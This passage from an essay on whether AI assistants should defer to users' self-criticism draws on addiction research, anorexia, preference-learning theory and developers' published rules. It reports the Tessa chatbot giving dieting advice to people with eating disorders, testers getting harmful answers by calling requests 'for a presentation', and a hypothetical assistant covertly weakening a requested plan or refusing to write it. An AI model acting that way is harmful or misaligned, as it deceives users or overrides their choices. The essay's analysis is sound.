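
More fundamentally, the two pathways may be hard to separate. *Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, a published commentary, raises this doubt in its title. Suppose two men watch the same amount of pornography, but one thinks it is harmless and has never tried to stop, while the other thinks it is wrong and has tried to stop forty times. The second man is more likely to say he is addicted. His moral disapproval explains why he tried to stop, but his attempts also gave him evidence about his self-control that the first man lacks.

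Later research supports both pathways. Lewczuk, Glica and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence Model*, found that dysregulation, habits of use and moral incongruence each contributed separately to feeling addicted. The largest test so far is Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues' *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (2026), which covers 66,994 people in 34 countries. Frequency of use was moderately to strongly associated with feeling addicted, while religiosity was only weakly associated with it. The association with frequency was stronger among people who disapproved more of pornography. Disapproval therefore seems to amplify people's worry about how much they watch, but the amount also matters.

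According to *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, distress that comes only from moral or religious concerns isn't enough to diagnose compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. The guidelines cite case studies in which people sought treatment for ordinary or even low levels of sexual behaviour.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to Nadia's game, because religions condemn pornography far more often than farming games. *Association between religiosity or spirituality and internet addiction*, a systematic review, found three studies of religion and problem gaming. In two of them, people who were more religious played less and had a lower risk of addiction.

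### The believer's reply

Daniel is a religious man who watches pornography twice a month and thinks he is addicted. If a therapist persuades him that he isn't, he can agree that he used the wrong word and still call the habit a sin. On that view, his distress is his conscience working properly. He may even feel worse, because he can no longer partly excuse the habit as an addiction.

The correlations can't show that he is wrong. In a survey of people who pad their expense claims, those who think it is dishonest would presumably feel worse than those who think everybody does it, and disapproval might well predict distress better than the sums involved would. Nobody would conclude that the people who disapprove should relax about fraud. The survey would help explain who feels guilty, but we couldn't use it to decide whether padding expenses is wrong.

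The same is true of pornography, and no study could show that Daniel's conviction is false. To change his mind, someone would have to argue with him about sex or about God. But his sincerity doesn't make him right. Huck Finn sincerely believed it was wrong to help Jim escape slavery, and a survey of whether other people felt guilty about doing such things wouldn't have corrected him.

Some of what Daniel believes is still open to evidence. He may think that pornography has ruined his concentration or that he can't go a month without it, and he could find out whether he is right. He may also be wrong about what his religion requires. In the *Spiritual Exercises* (1548), Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, describes someone who accidentally steps on two straws in the shape of a cross and decides that he has sinned. Ignatius calls this a mistaken judgment. He reserves "scruple" for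 when a person keeps being troubled by the thought that he sinned, although it also seems to him that he didn't. A priest who shares Daniel's faith could correct either kind of error without asking him to give up any part of that faith, but an adviser outside it is less able to do so.

Grubbs and colleagues want clinicians to work out which problem a patient has. Treatment can aim to reduce his use if it is excessive or, if the problem is moral incongruence, to resolve the conflict without encouraging him to think he is ill. This is sensible, but Daniel could resolve his conflict either by giving up pornography or by giving up the belief that it is wrong. A therapist who offered to help only with the second would be taking a side in a moral dispute that training in psychology doesn't qualify anyone to settle.

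### Rules that people obey without seeing the point

Daniel's reply depends on the conviction being his own. Some people feel just as guilty about breaking a rule that they have never really accepted. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, offers a way to tell the difference. It sorts motives by how fully a person has made them her own. Suppose four women each give up the same farming game:

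- The first stops because her partner gets angry when she plays. Ryan and Deci call this external regulation.
- The second stops because she would be ashamed to be a grown woman who plays farming games. This is introjected regulation, and her rule is an introjected standard, like the one that may lie behind Nadia's guilt. Obeying it may also make her proud.
- The third stops because she wants the time for the piano and thinks music matters. This is identified regulation.
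- The fourth has the same reason, and has also worked out how the piano fits with everything else she cares about. This is integrated regulation.

If a friend asks the second woman what is wrong with the game, she can say only that she would feel bad about playing it, whereas the third woman can talk about the piano. The second woman may still look to others like the most principled of the four, because nobody is making her stop and she feels strongly about it.

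This test needs care with religious rules. A believer may keep a dietary law whose purpose she doesn't know because she trusts that God had one. She can still explain why she follows it, just as a patient can have good reason to take a pill without understanding its chemistry. Her standard isn't introjected, but it would be if she stopped trusting God and kept the rule only because she felt dirty when she broke it.

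In a 1993 paper, Ryan, Scott Rigby and Kristi King applied the distinction to Christians. Some people prayed or went to church because they valued it, and others mainly because they would feel guilty or fear disapproval if they didn't. Valuing the practice was associated with better mental health, while acting from guilt or fear of disapproval was associated with worse. So the relation between religion and well-being seems to depend partly on why people practice their religion. We can't infer that Daniel is suffering from an introjected rule just because he is devout.

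In a large 2021 meta-analysis of students' motives, Joshua Howard and colleagues found that introjected motivation, which includes working out of guilt, was associated with more persistence but also with more signs of ill-being, such as anxiety. Identified motivation, which means seeing the point of the work, had an especially strong association with persistence, and students with this motivation tended to feel better than those driven by guilt. Intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, was associated with both success and well-being.

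These are correlations, and anxious students may be more prone to guilt. The questionnaires also usually combine guilt with pride, and pride may be less harmful. In 2009, Avi Assor and colleagues separated the two and found that people who acted mainly to avoid feeling guilty or worthless were worse off than those who acted to feel proud.

An introjected rule can still be a good one. A man who never drives drunk, but only because he would be ashamed to, is following a good rule for a poor reason. If guilt is the only reason Nadia can give against the game, her judgment needs examining, but she might find that it was right. She could then keep the rule and follow it with less misery.

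### When self-criticism is a symptom

In an eating disorder, the harsh judgment is part of the illness, whereas the people discussed so far in this section reached theirs in roughly the way people reach other opinions. The standard criteria for anorexia nervosa include an intense fear of gaining weight and judging oneself too much by weight or shape.

A woman with anorexia may judge that she shouldn't eat lunch and then eat it anyway because she is hungry. This is akrasia by Davidson's definition, and it is inverse because she badly needs the food. Her hunger is responding to that need. Few cases about a person's own good are this clear.

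But most ways of checking a judgment would miss the mistake. Watson trusts what people value in a cool moment, but she may be calm when she decides to skip lunch, and may have thought the same every day for two years. Arpaly would ask how well the judgment fits her other beliefs and desires, but it may fit them well because the illness has changed them too.

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart described this problem in 2003 after interviewing ten young women with anorexia. Most did well on a standard test of the capacity to make treatment decisions, since they understood the facts and could reason about them. But some cared so much about being thin that the risk of death hardly affected their decisions. Tan and her colleagues suggested that such values can come from the disorder itself, even though the patient sincerely holds them.

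Outsiders have better evidence here than they have about Nadia. A doctor can measure a patient's weight and heart rate, and her family may remember what she cared about before she became ill. Without such evidence, calling someone's self-criticism a symptom is too easy a way to win an argument, because anything she says in its defence can be treated as another symptom.

Depression can also distort self-criticism, and excessive guilt is one of its recognised symptoms. If Nadia said that she had stopped sleeping, saw no point in her job and felt she was wasting everybody's time, possible depression would be a more urgent concern than whether she was right about the game. She still enjoys playing, which is somewhat reassuring because people with depression often lose interest in things they used to like.

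### The Tessa chatbot

A request for a diet can therefore be a healthy decision or a symptom, and the wording may be the same in both cases. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had trouble with a chatbot that didn't take this into account.

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account. NEDA had decided to close its telephone helpline after more than 20 years and was promoting a chatbot called Tessa as a prevention resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it told her how much weight she could lose each week and gave her a daily calorie limit. Maxwell recognised the advice from a diet programme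 she had joined at the age of ten.

Tessa offered ordinary weight-loss advice to Maxwell, who had raised the subject of eating disorders and hadn't asked for a diet, so it wasn't even deferring to a mistaken judgment of hers. She said that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that focusing on weight loss makes an eating disorder worse. According to a summary of BBC News' *Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* (2023), other users said that Tessa kept recommending dieting after they told it they had an eating disorder.

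*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed the complaint. NEDA later deleted its statement. It took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

The people responsible disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said the team had limited it to prewritten answers because they didn't think AI was ready for these patients. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added a feature that generated new answers. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it.

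Generated text may not explain all of Tessa's mistaken advice, since a prewritten script can contain the same mistake. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Cass said that this advice came from a prewritten script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

### Chatbots and eating disorders since Tessa

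Chatbots may still be able to help people, despite Tessa's failure. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues had tested the prewritten version with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Women who used it worried slightly less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

A generative chatbot has since done well in a trial too. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported on Therabot, which they had designed for mental health treatment. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it or to wait. Those who used it improved more, including the group at risk of an eating disorder. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is.

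General-purpose chatbots have a worse record. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent requests about eating disorders to three popular chatbots and judged 23% of the answers harmful. For a 2025 report, its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about eating disorders, self-harm and drugs. They judged more than half of 1,200 answers harmful. ChatGPT sometimes refused at first but answered when they said the information was for a presentation. The group wrote its prompts to find failures, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users get harmful advice, and companies have since replaced the models.

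For *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), Amy Winecoff and Kevin Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about how generative AI could harm people with eating disorders. Some of the risks they list are obvious, such as helping someone hide her symptoms. Others, such as general health advice like Tessa's, would look helpful to most users. A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with what a person already believes about her body. Someone with anorexia who asks for a stricter meal plan may describe it as self-discipline and never mention the illness, because she may not think she has one.

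## Can an assistant tell which side is mistaken?

A doctor who doubts an anorexic patient's judgment about food can weigh her. An assistant that doubts Nadia's judgment about her game has only her messages and perhaps a log of her evenings, which could fit either someone who is right to disavow the game or someone who is mistaken.

Nadia might care most about music and her work, find the game hard to resist, and be right to be annoyed with herself. Or she might care a lot about rest, choose it most evenings, and feel much guiltier about it than she should. In either case, she would open the game at eight, feel bad at eleven, and ask for a strict plan. We couldn't tell which is true from a longer log, because it would only show more evenings of the same kind.

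Computer scientists ran into this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns what people want by observing what they do. The software looks for a reward function that would explain a person's choices. This function assigns a number to each thing she might do, according to how much she values it. The simplest versions assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. If Nadia plays on five evenings out of seven, such software will infer that she wants to play and treat the other two evenings as slips.

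### Software that allows for temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Software could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. So the researchers modeled people who make systematic mistakes because they have false beliefs or give in to temptation.

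For temptation, they used a formula from Ainslie's work on approaching rewards. A simple version divides a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Then $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

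It matters whether a person expects to act against her own preference. Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes the doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues then gave their model three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may be evenly split.

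Nadia's request for a strict plan looks a lot like Beth's detour, and a model of this kind would infer from it that she values whatever she would do instead of playing. But the model covers only some kinds of mistake, and feeling too guilty about a pleasure that is good for you isn't one of them. Such a hyperopic person might take the same detour around the doughnuts, and the model would infer that she prefers the café.

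### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that software can't work out from observation alone which mistakes a person makes. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns her goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. If π is her behaviour in every possible situation, then *p*(*R*) = π.

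The software sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. Here are three explanations of Nadia's evenings, adapted from the extreme cases in their paper:

| What Nadia wants | How she chooses | What she does |
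| --- | --- | --- |
| To play more than to read | She does what she wants most | Plays |
| To read more than to play | She does what she wants least | Plays |
| Nothing in particular | She plays whatever she wants | Plays |

The last two are silly, but the paper's main result is that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The silly explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs much more detail, because it also has to specify how strong each of Nadia's biases is and when it operates.

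Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't even let an assistant tell her goals from their exact opposites. If we take a sensible explanation and reverse both her goals and how she pursues them, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer when written as a program.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture that the paper supports with informal arguments, but the point about reversed goals doesn't depend on that conjecture.

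We never seriously suspect people of doing the opposite of what they want, because we take for granted that they are more or less sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs like this "normative assumptions". They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Once an assistant has such assumptions, it can learn a lot about Nadia, but it can't get them just by watching her. In her case, it needs an assumption about whether guilt over an apparently harmless pleasure is more likely to be a bias or an insight, which is also the question in dispute.

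Asking Nadia doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour. She might say the game is a waste of time because she has noticed that it is, or because she feels too guilty. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Knowing how a person reached her decision can help. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he must have the better hand. These goals are opposites, but we could tell which one she had if we knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. Similarly, an assistant can ask Nadia what she was thinking about when she called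 the hour wasted.

Researchers have since tried to make fewer assumptions. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether software could learn people's biases from data instead of having researchers specify them. The software still needed some help, such as an initial assumption that people are nearly rational. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required approximations that reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

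Economists face the same choice when a person's preferences change between planning and acting. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the original preferences seem the right ones to count if temptation caused the change, but the new ones do if the person has fallen ill or become a parent. This is sensible, but to apply it to Nadia, we would have to know whether her wish to play at eight o'clock is a temptation or a reasonable response to being tired.

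### How sure could an assistant be?

An assistant that has some assumptions can combine them with what Nadia tells it. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 100 users disavow a habit much as Nadia does, and that 30 of them are mistaken. The assistant asks each of them what the habit costs them. Of the 30 who are mistaken, 70% can't name any cost, which makes 21 people. Of the 70 who are right, only 20% can't name one, which makes 14. Nadia can't name a cost, so she is one of these 35 people, and 21 of the 35 are mistaken. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the probability that she is mistaken is:

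(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

Her answer has doubled the probability that she is mistaken, from 0.3 to 0.6. But suppose that 40% of the people who are right can't name a cost, instead of 20%. That makes 28 people, and the probability that Nadia is mistaken is 21 out of 49, or 0.43, so the same answer leaves her more likely to be right than mistaken. The two possibilities are equally likely if the figure is 30%.

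It is hard to say which figure is more realistic. People who are right to disavow a habit may well have trouble naming the harm it does, especially if the harm is that it kept them from doing something else. Nadia might say no if the assistant asks whether the game has harmed her sleep or work, but mention the piano if it asks what she would do with a free hour. A user typing on her phone late at night may also not feel like listing harms.

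The starting figure of 30% matters as well. This table shows the probability that Nadia is mistaken under different assumptions:

| Share of such users who are mistaken | If 20% of those who are right can't name a cost | If 40% can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

More evidence would help. Suppose Nadia also says she feels just as guilty about the game on holiday, when she has nothing else to do, and that people who are mistaken are twice as likely to say this as people who are right. Then a 0.6 probability that she is mistaken rises to 0.75, and a 0.43 probability rises to 0.6. But this calculation is correct only if her two answers are independent evidence. If she gave both because she finds it hard to describe her own life, the assistant would be counting largely the same evidence twice.

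An assistant that says "there is a 60% chance that you're wrong about this" would sound much more precise than it could honestly be. To replace such invented numbers with real ones, someone would need to know which users were mistaken.

### Learning from choices and learning from instructions

Two 2026 experiments compared the preferences people state to an AI system with the choices they make. Both found that choices were the better guide, which may seem to favour Nadia's habit over her judgment.

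Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. For each person, they set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, one given the person's 13 choices and the other given only the written instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang checked how often each agent had chosen the same lottery.

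The agent that saw past choices matched 74% of the new choices, compared with 71% for the agent that had written instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. The main problem seemed to be that people struggled to describe their preferences, because an agent matched 73% when Claude wrote its instructions from their choices.

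The advantage was small and didn't hold for everyone. The agent that used choices did better for 46% of participants, while the agent that used instructions did better for 28%. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people had picked the better one to act for them, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied people's reasons for wanting AI help with email. Fifty people who handle email at work each read 15 pairs of descriptions of emails they might have to answer, and chose which email in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. At the end, participants ranked these four factors by importance.

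On average, people ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relation to their choices. Effort had the strongest relation, with a correlation of about 0.6. When Lai and colleagues weighted the four factors according to the rankings, they predicted 57.7% of choices. Weights based on people's choices predicted 61.3%, and equal weights predicted 58.9%.

This is less dramatic than it sounds, since people ranked effort a close second, at 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. The behavioural weights also seem to come from the same choices they were used to predict, which would make them look better than they are.

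Lai and colleagues suggest an explanation that is more relevant to Nadia. Wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work, so people may give the reason that makes a better impression. They may also remember urgent emails more easily because they are stressful. Urgency came up in about 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66% of their comments afterwards. Nadia may likewise remember the guilt at eleven o'clock better than the pleasant hour before it.

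Neither experiment studied habits that people had disavowed. The participants had no reason to think their choices were wrong, and success in both experiments meant predicting those choices. By that standard, an assistant could do very well by predicting that Nadia will play again tomorrow. She would probably agree, and she wants a plan because she expects to play again. Ellis and Huang say that people's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to make a good impression makes what they say differ from what they choose, and they leave such cases to future research.

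In the study, when an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So whether an assistant follows Nadia's judgment or her habit may depend partly on which company made it.

### Finding one's own values in someone else

People might be better than software at telling which side is mistaken, since they know a lot about human life, but they tend to see their own values in other people. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), who ran the experiment about Mark's true self, also asked people about changes in character, such as a neglectful father becoming a devoted one, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to say the true self had emerged when the change was for the better. In another study, liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes that matched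 their own politics.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the last two studies with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 people in the originals. They found both effects again. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the preference for good changes was smaller than in the original study (0.20, down from 0.39), and the effect of politics was larger (0.35, up from 0.04). People also saw somewhat more of the true self in behaviour they thought society approved of. If that applies to Nadia, people who think society admires hard work may be inclined to say the real Nadia is the one who wants to quit.

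This tendency can also distort the evidence an observer uses. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that people's views of whether someone is happy, what she values and whether she is weak-willed depend on whether they approve of what she does. Someone who disapproves of games may therefore think Nadia spends her evenings unhappily giving in to temptation, while a keen player may think she is content and worries too much. Most of this research concerns moral questions, though, so people may be less biased about a farming game.

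It may also have affected the doughnut experiment. The judges who thought the person preferred the café might have been allowing for temptation, or they might just have thought that a sensible person wants vegetables. Researchers could find out which by swapping the two restaurants and keeping the routes the same.

A language model could easily have the same bias, because it learns from text that people wrote. To test this, researchers could give a model copies of Nadia's message that differ only in the habit. She might spend an hour playing a farming game in one, solving chess problems in another and watching reality television in a third, and report no harm in any of them. They would also ask the model separately how worthwhile each activity is. If it defended the chess but helped her quit the television, it would be relying on its own opinion of the activities, since she said the same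 things about each. Some differences would be reasonable, because an hour of running has health benefits that an hour of television doesn't. The fairest comparisons would therefore be between habits that differ in prestige but have similar effects.

### Signs that a disavowal is mistaken

An assistant could rely less on its own taste by looking for signs that don't depend much on whether it approves of the game.

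| What to ask about | Suggests she is mistaken | Suggests she is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs | She can't name any, even when asked what she would do with the time | She names something that matters to her |
| Stability | She condemns the game only when she is tired | She thinks the same on a Saturday morning |
| Source of the standard | She would only feel guilty, and can't say what is wrong with playing | She can explain the rule and would apply it to other people |
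| A trial break | She misses the rest and fills the hour with something worse | She enjoys what she does instead |

The addiction research described earlier gives some support for asking what harm a habit does. Most people who said they were addicted to Instagram didn't report the symptoms of addiction, so asking for specifics can reveal that a label is wrong. But asking is less reliable for detecting that a habit is harmful, because people fail to notice some harms, such as slightly worse sleep.

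A stable opinion can still be wrong, as it often is in anorexia, so stability is a weaker sign than it looks. Nadia's answer may also depend on whether the assistant asks about tomorrow or ten years from now.

Knowing where a standard came from is useful because a person is less likely to have examined an introjected one, though it may still be correct.

In 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported a more direct test of breaks, in which they paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These people reported slightly higher well-being than those who kept their accounts, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended. So some people learn something from a break, or at least lose the habit. But the experiment measured average effects and wasn't designed to identify which people had been mistaken about their own use.

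A break would also relieve Nadia's guilt, so it would be fairer to compare a week without the game with a week when she has decided in advance that she may play. If she still feels guilty that week, she could at least look at how she slept and whether she got anything done. None of the research on these signs compared people whose disavowals were mistaken with people whose disavowals were sound, so it doesn't show how much weight each sign deserves.

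### Questions that make people think

An assistant could also help Nadia work out her opinion. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that does something like this. In their main study, 21 participants taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour, using a simple simulation in which characters pick apples in each other's orchards. The system worked as follows:

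1. It showed the participant a few varied examples and asked whether each was respectful and why.
2. It guessed which features the participant cared about and suggested others they might want to consider.
3. The participant said whether those features mattered, and could revise their earlier answers.
4. It asked about the example it was least sure of.
5. It used the whole conversation to judge new examples.

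Its judgments were 68% accurate, on a measure that adjusts for one answer being more common, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In a smaller study of nine people, about what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, the corresponding figures were 65% and 53%. However, a conventional program trained on 30 labelled examples from each person did better in the car study, reaching 79%.

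An assistant could adapt this for Nadia by asking her about particular evenings. She might say that playing is fine after a hard day, not fine while a friend is waiting for a call, and wasteful on an ordinary Tuesday. The assistant could then ask what is different about Tuesday. It would learn more from these answers than from a general verdict, and Nadia might find that she objects to playing on fewer evenings than she thought.

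But the system's suggestions also led several participants to revise their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If an assistant asks Nadia whether she might just need more rest and she says yes, she may have recognised something about herself, or accepted a pleasant idea from an assistant that sounded confident.

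Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme version of this problem, in which software shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An assistant could make the same mistake by talking Nadia out of her guilt and then treating her new enthusiasm for the game as proof that the guilt was wrong. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking for her reasons before suggesting any, suggesting reasons on both sides, and asking again a few days later.

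### A study that could settle the question

The long-term trial described earlier, which would randomly assign people to quit a habit or keep it, could also test whether an assistant can tell who is mistaken. Before the assignment, an assistant would interview each participant and record how likely it thought their disavowal was to be mistaken. Nobody would see these ratings until the trial ended, so they couldn't influence what happened.

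Researchers can't observe the same person both quitting and keeping a habit over the same five years, but they can compare groups. If the assistant can tell who is mistaken, then among people it rated as probably mistaken, those who kept the habit should do better than those who quit. The reverse should hold among people it rated as probably right. If keeping the habit is equally good for people with either rating, the ratings don't help identify who is mistaken, even if most people are.

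The researchers should also compare the assistant with simpler methods, such as a friend's opinion or the four signs in the table. They could give one version of the assistant only a log of each person's behaviour, another only a short message like Nadia's, and a third a full conversation. This would show how much the conversation adds. It would also provide real figures for the Bayesian example, at least for the kinds of habit in the trial.

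They would still have to decide what counts as doing better. Suppose the people who kept their games were happier and those who quit had learned more. A hedonist would say that quitting was a mistake, while someone who values achievement for its own sake might say it was right. The study would settle the question for people whose happiness, health and achievements would all benefit from the same choice. For the others, an assistant could report the likely results of quitting, but Nadia would still have to decide how much she cares about each.

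## What should an assistant do when it suspects the self-criticism is wrong?

Suppose an assistant has asked Nadia some sensible questions and now thinks she is probably wrong about her evenings, but she is still waiting for a strict plan. The assistant's reply depends partly on the company that trained it, because the largest developers now publish documents describing how their models should treat people.

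### What the developers' rules say

The October 29, 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

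An assistant can be faithful to a person's intent without obeying her literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers who once mentioned that she likes predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it tells her so and lets her correct it. An assistant that remembered Nadia talking about the piano last month could bring it up in the same way.

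Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to her case. It warns against models that only follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval, and against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. It can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made.

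An assistant may tell Nadia that her hour could be good rest, but may not act as if she had agreed. Whether it *should* tell her is less clear, since the passage says only that the model can do so "when appropriate". The examples don't help much, because in them the likely mistake is the impulse, while an assistant that doubts Nadia's self-criticism suspects that the mistake is her restraint. One example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes another, a user who has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model asks whether he wants to make an exception, and orders it if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it orders them without asking.

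Under the sweets rule, if Nadia adopts a plan and then asks at eight o'clock the next evening which crops to plant, the assistant should remind her of the plan once and then answer. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, so that an earlier rule is at least quite hard to undo. Schelling's traveller, who would pay extra to have the television disconnected, would probably agree.

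In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. It describes flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

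The constitution would let Claude write Nadia's plan, but it doesn't settle what else Claude should tell her. The "unhealthy pattern" could be an hour of farming every night or calling herself wasteful every night. Asking what she would endorse on reflection doesn't settle it either, because she has already reflected and condemned the game. An assistant that expects further reflection to change her mind is making a prediction that could be wrong.

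In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think documents like these have a more general weakness. The documents express values in ordinary words and leave the model to interpret them, without explaining what separates a value from an addiction or a passing fad. Edelman and colleagues would prefer structured descriptions of what people care about and why, though they admit that this approach is still mostly theoretical. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. An assistant could likewise ask what Nadia means by a well-spent evening.

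We also can't tell from the published rules what reply Nadia would actually get. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Six possible responses

An assistant could respond to Nadia in at least six ways, from the least interference with her request to the most:

1. It writes the strict plan and adds nothing.
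2. It writes the plan and asks what the game costs her, or what she would do with the hour.
3. It writes the plan but declines to echo her harsher remarks. If she calls herself pathetic, it doesn't agree, and it doesn't title the plan "How to stop wasting your life".
4. It states the reasons for keeping the game, such as that she enjoys it and reports no harm, and leaves the decision to her.
5. It advises her not to quit.
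6. It writes a plan that it expects to fail and presents it as the strict plan she asked for.

The assistant openly gives Nadia reasons to keep the habit, or advises her not to quit, only in the fourth and fifth options. It can combine either option with a full plan.

The order of a reply matters too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the Spec as it stood before the October revision, includes an example in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the company ethically. Nadia has even less to justify. If the assistant asked what she gives up for the game before helping her, she would feel she had to pass a test to get help, whereas she could more easily ignore the question if it came after the plan.

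An assistant can decline to echo Nadia's self-criticism without treating her as fragile. OpenAI says that a model should generally roast a user who asks for it. If Nadia wants jokes about a grown woman who worries about turnips, the assistant can supply them. Sincerely agreeing that she is lazy would be different, because the assistant knows only that she plays a game for an hour after dinner.

An assistant that advises against quitting might go further and refuse to write the plan. The philosopher Hausman reports the view that refusing help can be paternalistic even when it leaves a person's freedom intact. In his example, Martha won't help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary would benefit from solving it alone. Mary can still solve it or ask someone else. Similarly, Nadia could quit without the assistant's help, but by refusing, the assistant would be trying to manage her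 life when she had asked for a list of steps.

### Why quietly weakening the plan is deception

Suppose the assistant privately decides that the game is good for Nadia. It gives her a plan that starts next Monday, leaves the game on her tablet, and allows an hour of play after any "difficult day", and it calls this plan strict. The assistant has deliberately led Nadia to believe, falsely, that this is an honest attempt at the strict plan she asked for. It has deceived her even though each step might appear in some reasonable plan and it may never write a false sentence about farming games.

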